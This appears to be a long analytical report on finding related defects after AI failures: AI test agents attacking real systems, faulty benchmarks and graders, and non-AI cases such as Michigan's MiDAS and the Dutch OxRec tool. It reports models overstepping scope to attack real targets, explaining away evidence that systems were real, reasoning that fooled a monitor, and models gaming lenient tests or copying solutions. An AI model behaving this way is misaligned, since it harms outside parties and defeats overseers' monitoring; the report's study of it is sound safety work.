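| OpenAI, 5 July | An outage | The package service | A compromise of that service | The agents' behaviour and the earlier warnings |
| OpenAI, from July | The Hugging Face attack | About 50 petabytes of data | Over 100 organisations to notify by 26 September | Unfinished in October |
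| Anthropic, 23 July | OpenAI's announcement | 141,006 runs | Three incidents | A set of transcripts with internet access |
| Anthropic, August to September | The fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts | No further case of similar severity | Cases without signs of internet access |

The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out less severe cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate check of recent internal tests, which found various mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes. Models had used some of these mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. Investigators need such near misses to work out how common the underlying fault is.

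A search this large also has to limit false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 100 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 92,000 to read, compared with 920 at a rate of one in 10,000. Reviewers therefore have a strong incentive to make the second stage strict, which tends to lower its detection rate. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. When Anthropic checked its training environments earlier in the year, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

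A more basic limitation is that the first stage looked for internet access. This suits a search for other tests that were open to the internet by mistake, but it could miss a model that behaved just as recklessly inside a closed network, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company's own systems. Whether this matters depends on what caused the incidents, and Anthropic changed its view of the cause.

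### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own behaviour. Staff had told Claude that it had no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open, and Claude appeared to believe that the real companies it attacked were part of a simulation. By 31 August Anthropic was describing an operational failure combined with two alignment problems. On 9 September it withdrew the first explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

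In an experiment directly relevant to the withdrawn claim, researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had received during its incident, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, called the systems simulated in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%.

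The comparison probably overstates the difference somewhat, because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model was working on a task and was not asked. But the gap between 79% and 1% is too large to be explained by that alone. Together with the replays described in the previous section, it is good evidence that the model could recognise a real system but tended not to when doing so would have interfered with its task.

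Anthropic also found that one apparent sign its models were becoming safer was weaker than it had seemed. In July it had pointed out that its newest model, an internal research prototype, stopped in one run as soon as it identified its target as real. When researchers replayed that run from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

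The change of explanation affects how widely to search. If the cause was an open connection, Anthropic needed to find and close any others. But a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence could cause related defects wherever the model worked unsupervised, including places where it was supposed to have internet access. Someone at another laboratory who read only the July account might have checked the network settings and stopped there.

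A case found outside Anthropic helps separate the two causes. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it continued even after AISI told it that the target was a real person outside the exercise. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

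The behaviour doesn't require a connection left open by mistake, because it occurred in AISI's test without one. Such a mistake probably was necessary for Anthropic's four incidents, since the company believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Removing either the open connection or the models' tendency to behave this way might have prevented those four incidents, but only removing the tendency would have helped in AISI's test.

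Anthropic has looked for the second cause in its earlier models and training data, with partial success. It found examples of biased reasoning in training transcripts, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. Until somebody identifies the cause, its extent is hard to determine, and the practical choice is to search for the behaviour itself, which will be slower and less exact than searching for web addresses.

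### One supplier and its other customers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one partner, Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions the site's earlier reporting of three breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor, and argues that the problem lies more in the supply of tests than in the models. Kumari's list of the year's similar incidents includes one involving Meta's model Muse Spark, which she also connects to weaknesses in testing environments and access controls.

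Shared suppliers are a natural place to look for related defects. The vendor of the hospital's summariser knows which other hospitals run version 4.2, and a testing company knows which laboratories have used the same environment. No laboratory can search another's logs, so only the supplier, or a group of its customers acting together, can establish the full extent of condition. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the first review and started its own investigation.

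Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July and had identified the three incidents by Friday the 24th, but it did not notify Irregular until Monday the 27th. Any other customers using the same set-up could have kept running it over the weekend. A short warning on Friday would have been better, even if it contained little more than a request to check every connection.

The extent of cause goes beyond one supplier. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and any two organisations can make that mistake if each assumes the other has checked. Anthropic therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, not just Irregular, to adopt new practices. It asked them to verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and monitor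 the run so that they can end it.

The written scope may be the weakest of these precautions. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder of what was in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, a long time for an opening instruction to remain effective. But the experiment inserted the reminder after the model had already gone out of scope. A clear rule from the start might prevent the first step, which is probably easier than reversing it.

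The supplier explains some of that summer's incidents, but not all. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI ran itself, and AISI opened its test to the internet on purpose. Even three breaches involving the same supplier are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because a company that runs many risky tests for many laboratories would be involved in several incidents even if its work were no worse than anyone else's. A fair comparison would need the number of tests each supplier ran, how many were open to the internet by mistake, and how many of those ended without harm.

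### What the outside reviewers could examine

On 26 August, the day of OpenAI's technical report, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published an investigation of how the models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. Neither assignment was to check whether OpenAI had found all the other incidents, and OpenAI was reviewing for itself why the early warnings had gone no further. The company that had made the mistakes was therefore largely left to answer the two questions that matter most in a search for related defects.

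One can also reasonably object to calling such reviews independent, because the company decides who gets access, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. But the records belong to the company, so the alternative is usually no access at all. It is better to judge independence by what the reviewers may examine and publish, which can vary a lot, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

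In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had seen only the internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

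Neither publication covers the break-ins. METR has a separate agreement to investigate those, initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, which can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Access to those transcripts is more important for finding related defects, because it lets METR test whether Anthropic set the boundary correctly. In November, The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* still described this as a separate inquiry, and its results were apparently still pending.

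A model's reasoning can also persuade an AI transcript reviewer that everything is simulated, as happened with the Anthropic monitor described earlier. Anthropic's own analysts made much the same mistake in July, when they took Claude's stated beliefs at face value. The scan of 481 million transcripts did find that incident again, so an AI reviewer doesn't always accept such reasoning, but the scan might have missed a case with a more convincing explanation.

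Anthropic's later analysis also relied heavily on AI graders to classify the models' writing, and staff couldn't check every grade by hand. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as replays with and without a warning. A grader that is too lenient will be lenient in both, which distorts the difference less than it distorts either rate. This is a good reason to put more trust in the comparison than in any single percentage when considering the finding that evidence that the situation was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour. METR could test the graders by reading a random sample of transcripts itself.

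In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Such work could prevent future incidents, but it doesn't check the 50 petabytes of old records. Inc. Russia adds that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material for security or commercial reasons. A reviewer under the first restriction could easily miss a case like Anthropic's fourth incident.

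## Rechecking test scores and trained models after a faulty grader or benchmark

Anthropic used AI graders to study its incidents, but developers also use graders to choose which model to release and what to reward in training. A grader is anything that scores a model's work, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or another model. A faulty grader casts doubt on every score it gave, every comparison based on those scores and every model trained on them.

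Suppose the vendor of the hospital's summariser chose version 4.2 over version 4.1 because an AI judge accepted 950 of 1,000 test summaries from version 4.2 and 930 from version 4.1. The judge was given the same shortened notes as version 4.2, so it couldn't detect that a "not" was missing. If a pharmacist finds 60 such errors among the 950, the true score is 890, and the vendor should have kept version 4.1. If the judge had instead scored both versions too low by the same amount, the vendor would still have chosen the better version.

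### The coding benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the remaining tasks.

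OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for, such as fixes for three faults in a mathematics library when the description covered only one.

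The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest possible honest score was 83.6%, so a model scoring 80.9% was already close to the maximum. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed them and those problems would have been left out.

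GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A test that requires a name missing from the problem description therefore favors models that have already been exposed to the answer. This can change the ranking, so it is worse than a fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

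### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had checked whether models had memorized Pro's solutions, and found fewer and milder cases than with Verified. But it didn't describe any check of Pro's tests, although faulty tests were one of its two main reasons for dropping Verified.

There was good reason to expect the same fault, because both benchmarks take their problems and tests from the history of real software projects. Programmers wrote each test to confirm that their own solution for one particular change worked, not to accept every other valid solution. A small check would probably have been enough to find the fault. If 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, a random sample of 20 would have contained about six of them, and the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a thousand.

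OpenAI audited Pro in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The faults were much as before, including overly strict tests and requirements missing from the description.

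The estimate could be too high or too low. The engineers knew they were reviewing only flagged tasks, so they may have expected to find faults, although they had to form their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They did not review the other 445 tasks. If 5% of those were broken, there would be about 22 more.

Models also seem to have passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these. They were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 that the model passed despite some other fault. The same calculation with the agents' lower counts leaves 26. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been too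 strict, but the model may also have found the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Other organisations had adopted SWE-Bench Pro too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would track the benchmark because it gave a clearer signal. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without publishing corrected scores, and anyone who maintains such a dashboard now has to decide what to do with the old ones.

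Some decisions may also need rechecking, since OpenAI uses its evaluations to decide on deployment and safety measures. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, and underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it when deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards.

### Three corrections that produced new scores

How much of an old result can be saved depends on where the fault was. If the scoring formula was wrong, researchers can recalculate the scores from stored results. If the answer key was wrong, they can regrade the stored answers. If the question itself was wrong, they have to run the model on a new one, but the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

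METR's correction was of the first kind. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model would complete half the time. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026 the calculation included a penalty on β that made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at an even longer task length. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

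The same mistake had lowered the 80% horizons, which METR calculates as h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a hypothetical case where removing the penalty reduced h from 12 hours to 10 and raised β from 0.6 to 0.7, the 80% horizon would rise from about 71 minutes to 83, so cutting every old figure by 20% would give the wrong 80% horizons.

METR could redo the calculation without rerunning any model, and because it fits each model separately, correcting one model's figure doesn't depend on correcting another's. It also publishes its analysis code and raw data, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so other people can check the result. The corrected figures can be compared with each other but not with copies of the old ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32), so a forecast that started from an uncorrected figure could be early by about a third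 of the horizons' doubling time.

METR then looked for other mistakes in its statistical model, the kind of search for related defects that OpenAI skipped when it recommended Pro. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR also changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record but reduced its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the original 12-hour horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, although most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

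METR could not recalculate the task lengths. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It later found that about one estimate in five was off by more than a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Paying people to do the long tasks would help more than further statistical analysis.

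ARC Prize's correction to ARC-AGI-3 was also mostly a change of formula. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. To score a level, the human's number of actions is divided by the model's, and the result is squared. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the human figure changed from the second-best player to the median player on each level. The cap on efficiency in a level rose from 100% to 115% of the human figure. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the median player 30 and the model 60, the model's score for that level would rise from 11% to 25%.

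ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an early choice made by luck could rule out the best route. Also, a player who beat the human figure on every level but one could still score less than 100%. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, probably because a model gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish, whatever the human figure is. But half a point would double the score of a model at 0.5%, so a small correction can matter for low-scoring models.

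Anyone with the old action counts can apply the new formula to them. But ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of its 25 public games on the same day, so a rescored run from March may come from a slightly different game than the current version. Evaluators also stop a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions. If that limit rose along with the human figure, the old records don't include what a stopped model would have done with more moves.

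On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the page for its set of very hard mathematics problems, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It promised to publish corrected scores once people had checked the flagged problems. By 12 June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, which suggests that the human review found more faulty problems than the first scan.

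If each of those errors had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version but that the ranking of models was similar. One would expect this if the errors affected all models about equally. Epoch first published new scores for "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Other models still had only their old scores, which aren't comparable with the new ones.

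| Correction | What changed | What old results can't supply | Old and new figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | The curve-fitting formula | True lengths of most long tasks | Comparable once recalculated |
| ARC Prize, April | The scoring formula and 15 public games | Play on the new game versions | Comparable only where the game is unchanged |
| Epoch AI, June | 135 problems corrected and 12 removed | Answers to reworded problems | Not comparable |

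Epoch AI also wrote that the new version showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Readers can judge that only by comparing models on the same version. Suppose an old model scored 40% on the first version and 52% on the second, and a new model scores 70% on the second. The real gain is 18 points, but comparing the new model's score with the old model's first-version score would give 30. Epoch has kept the first version available, so researchers can compare scores on both versions for any model they can still run.

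### Faults that enter through training

A faulty grader used in training changes the model itself, and correcting the model's test scores doesn't undo that change. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever the grader rewards, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. If a laboratory made its training tasks the way the coding benchmarks were made, overly strict tests could teach a model to guess function names, and overly lenient ones could teach it to stop before finishing the work.

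Such a fault can be hard to see in an average score. Suppose 5% of the training tasks have lenient tests that a shortcut always passes, while honest work passes 60% of the time on any task. A model that can't tell the tasks apart does better by working honestly, but one that can recognise the lenient tasks does best by taking the shortcut on those and working honestly on the rest. This second model would look almost normal on a general test, so the laboratory has to test it on tasks that resemble the faulty ones.

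Faults that damage the evidence people use to check a model are even harder to deal with. For example, monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its reward code could read this reasoning during training. If the reasoning affected the rewards, the model may have learned to write reasoning that earns high rewards rather than to behave well. Monitors might then see fewer warning signs even though the model was no safer.

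The laboratory would first list every training run that used that version of the reward code, then check whether the code used the reasoning it received when scoring. A program that checks only a finished file would ignore the reasoning, but one that searches the whole output for the right number could reward a model that mentions the number in its reasoning and then gives a different answer. This matters more than the share of training runs exposed, since a run should have done little harm if the reasoning never affected its scores. The laboratory would then check models that were built from an affected run or trained on its outputs, and other graders that use the same code.

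### Retesting, retraining and disclosure

The hospital's vendor would need three remedies for its faulty judge. It can retest version 4.2 by marking the stored summaries again, this time against the full notes. If it used the judge's marks to train another model, it may have to retrain that model. It should also tell the hospitals that the 95% score they relied on was really 89%.

Retesting usually takes the least work and should come first, but the test must not depend on anything the fault damaged. If a model has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning will find no problem whether or not the model misbehaves. A better test is to change a fact that should affect the model's decision and see whether its actions change, as Anthropic did when it replayed Mythos 5's transcripts. The laboratory could also compare the model with a copy saved before the faulty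 training began.

Retraining can remove the fault's influence, but only if it starts from a copy saved before the faulty step. This follows the laboratory rule of going back to the last good control. Training the finished model further is quicker, but it may only suppress the behaviour in the situations that the new training covers. A full retraining can be very expensive and would not be justified for a minor quirk, such as a tendency to mention goblins. It makes more sense when a test finds serious harm, or when the fault has made proper testing for such harm impossible.

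Disclosure is for people who relied on evidence or outputs that the laboratory can no longer support. An outside reviewer may have cited a model's clean reasoning as evidence of safety, or another developer may have trained on the model's outputs. Neither can tell from the repaired model that the earlier evidence was unsound. A useful notice would give the affected versions, the dates and the share of training involved, and state which published claims the laboratory now withdraws.

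If a bug weakens a safety claim that other people are using, they need to know while the laboratory is still retesting, even if it has not proved harm, because they may be making decisions based on that claim. The laboratory need not publish every bug, since training runs can contain so many small ones that publishing them all would bury the important ones.

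## Rechecking decisions, documents and code that had already been accepted

A laboratory with a faulty grader can publish corrected scores, but a government with a faulty fraud detector may already have fined people and must decide whether to reopen their cases or wait for complaints. Companies face a similar choice with documents and code that customers have accepted. In the public cases, the widest search covered more than 60,000 decisions, while one authority with a faulty tool rechecked none.

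### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS flagged 53,633 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In many cases, no employee of the state's unemployment agency had checked the finding. Michigan charged quadruple penalties, the highest in the country, and collected them from people's wages and tax refunds (Government Technology).

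Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and a court settlement later made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). But this did not help people the system had already accused. Late in 2016, the agency and the US Department of Labor finished reviewing 22,427 of the old cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017)). Michigan congressman Sander Levin called for a review of all the remaining cases, and the agency agreed.

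The wider review ended in August 2017. It covered every unappealed fraud finding from the period, including those an investigator had looked at after the computer flagged the case. The table's figures come from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except the numbers of reversals, which were calculated from its percentages.

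| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

If the agency had left out the second group because a person had already checked those cases, about 9,900 wrong findings would have stayed in place. The investigators may have prevented some errors, but the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many, because the cases sent to them may have differed from the others to begin with.

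The 93% error rate from the first review was also a poor estimate for the remaining cases. If the agency had applied it to all 62,784 cases, it would have expected about 58,400 wrong findings, some 14,000 too many. Halfway through the second review, it was reversing only 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). The rate depended on which cases staff read first, so only a random sample could have given an early estimate for the whole group.

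In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't owed but hadn't meant to cheat. In others, the agency had used wages that an employer reported for a whole quarter, and later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks of the claim. "93% wrong" therefore fairly describes the fraud findings, but not every calculation behind them.

Only 4,955 cases had been settled on appeal, about 7% of the total, so a search that relied on appeals would have missed nearly all of the wrong findings. Appeals can still be a useful warning. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions they reviewed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to everyone, but it was high enough to justify checking a sample of unappealed cases.

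The agency never publicly established what had gone wrong. According to Government Technology, it would neither confirm nor deny a problem moving data from its 30-year-old mainframe. Not knowing the cause matters less when staff reread every case. Unlike the hospital, Michigan had no known pattern it could use to narrow its list of cases, so a full review was the safest substitute.

The state agreed to refund more than $20.8 million and, a month before the review ended, dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR (2017)). But the earliest findings were by then almost four years old, and a refund could not undo the harm to people who had spent years without the money or accused of fraud.

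Reversing a finding also doesn't guarantee that collection stops. One woman told Bridge Michigan that the state had cleared her of fraud but was still taking money from her, and that it had intercepted her $614 tax refund in 2017. Her lawyer said he heard of similar problems every day. These accounts don't show how common the problem was, but they illustrate why a search has to follow the later effects of a wrong finding as well as locate the finding itself. A correction is unfinished if one database lists a person as cleared while another still lists a debt.

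### Dutch probation advice

A risk tool used by the Dutch probation service had a clearer fault, and the search that followed was much narrower. Probation officers began using the tool, OxRec, in 2018. It is a formula that estimates whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years. Officers consider the result when advising prosecutors, judges and prisons, for example on whether someone should undergo treatment or stay away from a certain place.

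In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate found that programmers had swapped two of the formulas. The software scored people who had been in prison with the formula for people who hadn't, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the general formula instead of the published 0.571. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* traces both faults to the day the service began using the tool, so they had affected scores for more than seven years.

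The inspectorate estimated the effect by running possible combinations of answers through the faulty and the intended versions:

| Type of reoffending | Risk category too low | Risk category too high | Category unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 14.4% | 6.7% | 78.8% |
| Violent offence | 4.2% | 1.7% | 94.2% |

Every predicted percentage was wrong, but many errors were too small to change the category. A score of 35% that should have been 37% is "medium" either way. Because this was a simulation, the shares among real suspects may differ. The estimate also includes errors caused by flaws in how the service had adapted the tool. For example, the Dutch version treats everyone as if they had no severe mental illness. The service repaired the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, but that alone won't remove all the errors in the table.

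Nobody has established how many people received the wrong advice. The inspectorate didn't examine this, although an English version of its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), could suggest that it did by putting the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter. The government says in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that finding out is impossible, because an officer's advice always rests on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

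That is probably true of the original advice, but some cases are still worth reopening. The inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, which suggests that many of the old answers are still on file. The service could recalculate those scores, find the people whose category changes, and ask an officer to reassess those still in prison or under supervision. This would give them a sound assessment while it could still make a difference, though it wouldn't show what an officer would have written in 2021.

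The argument from human judgement also assumes that officers were fairly independent of the tool. An internal podcast had told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and the inspectorate found that they hadn't learned enough about the tool to recognise when it was unreliable. In Michigan, investigators were also involved between the computer's output and the decision, and the state later reversed 44% of the findings that involved them.

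Waiting for complaints would work especially badly here, because the people affected cannot easily tell that their scores were wrong. Most of them had their risk scored too low, so they also have little reason to object. If only people whose scores were too high came forward, a review based on complaints would miss most of the errors and give a misleading picture of the fault.

The inspectorate told the service about its concerns in July 2025, but the service didn't pause OxRec until 12 February 2026. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the state secretary explains that many officers used the tool and first needed new working arrangements, including having a colleague check the advice. While it prepared these arrangements, the service could have added a warning to each new piece of advice so that judges knew not to rely on the score.

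The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, with duties that start in 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to examine where ordinary statistics ends and AI begins. The answer affects which legal duties apply, but the reasons for rechecking are the same either way.

### Essays with provisional scores

In 2025 an AI system scored most of the essays in Massachusetts's annual school tests, the MCAS. The state's education department sends schools preliminary results so that they can report mistakes, and in mid-July a teacher in Lowell noticed that some of these scores didn't match the essays. A school official told Boston.com that one essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025)). Two others were off by one and two points.

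The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be scored again. The department put the total at about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, and had resolved the problem by early August, about three weeks after the teacher's report. Families normally receive the full results in autumn, so few can have made decisions based on a wrong score. The article reports that one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

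According to DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), human scorers were already giving a second score to 10% of the AI-scored essays in grades 3 to 8 and to every essay in grade 10. If all 1,400 errors were spread evenly across grades 3 to 8, the human scorers should have read about 140 of the misscored essays, but the department learned of the problem from the schools.

The fault may have arisen after the second scoring. But 140 bad scores among 75,000 essays would also be easy to overlook, because two careful readers often disagree by a point. A check of average agreement can pass even when a few pupils get a zero for good work. It would be better to send every large disagreement and every long essay that scored zero to a third reader.

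Cognia also rechecked scores in randomly chosen batches. This has the same weakness, since a batch of 500 essays would contain only about one misscored essay. The teacher, by contrast, knew the pupils and could see at once that a zero was wrong. Issuing results as provisional makes good use of such knowledge, because it invites objections before anyone has relied on the decision. But it works less well for pupils whose teachers don't have time to read the essays.

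### Invented citations at a law firm

A legal citation is easier to check than an essay score because a legal database can usually confirm whether the case exists. In May 2025 the law firm Butler Snow filed two motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's suit against Alabama's former prisons commissioner. The prisoner's lawyers found that five citations in the motions were to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the argument. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm, had taken the citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and the colleague who signed the motions hadn't checked them either.

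At a hearing six days later, the judge asked William Lunsford, the head of the practice group, whether he had checked for other invented citations, in this case or elsewhere, before asking to skip the hearing. He had filed that request a few hours after the court demanded an explanation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), he had not checked first. By the time of the hearing, he had spent about four hours reviewing old emails and drafts, and the firm had reviewed nine filings from three other cases. Neither review found anything more.

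After the hearing the firm widened its search to everything that five of its lawyers had filed in Alabama's federal courts, or in the appeals court above them, since 1 April 2023. Butler Snow (2025) reported that 40 of the 52 case files contained citations, and that its staff had read all of them. It also hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, whose team of 28 lawyers separately checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Neither team found another invented case. The firm reported this on 2 June, 18 days after the prisoner's lawyers had raised the problem.

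Both teams read every citation, so the result doesn't depend on sampling. The start date was also cautious because it was the day the lawyers joined the firm, almost a year before Reeves said he started using AI products.

The choice of which courts and lawyers to search was less cautious. The searches left out the work of the firm's other lawyers and filings in a federal court in Georgia, where Lunsford was due at a hearing the day after the Alabama one. They are strong evidence that these five lawyers hadn't filed more invented cases in the courts covered, but weak evidence about the rest of the firm, which has more than 350 lawyers.

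The underlying problem, unchecked citations, also went beyond ChatGPT. The lawyer who signed the motions said he didn't normally check citations his supervisors added, and Lunsford said the team often reused citations from its earlier briefs. An ordinary typing mistake could have spread in the same way. Butler Snow's new rule that somebody must confirm every citation before filing addresses this better than a ban on chatbots would.

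The court publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It chose not to suspend them in light of Morgan Lewis's findings. It released the firm without a penalty, mostly because of the firm's earlier precautions and its response. The search must have been expensive and it found nothing, but it reassured the court and the Alabama attorney general's office, which had wanted to know whether other prison cases were affected. Giving credit for a thorough search also gives other firms a reason to do one.

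### Deloitte's two reports

Butler Snow argued that its legal points were correct because real cases supported them. The court gave it no credit for this, calling it "a stroke of pure luck". The consulting firm Deloitte made a similar argument when people found invented sources in its reports to governments.

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to a partial refund for a government report that contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that didn't exist. An outside researcher had found the errors. A new version of the report disclosed the use of AI. The firm said this hadn't affected the substance of the report.

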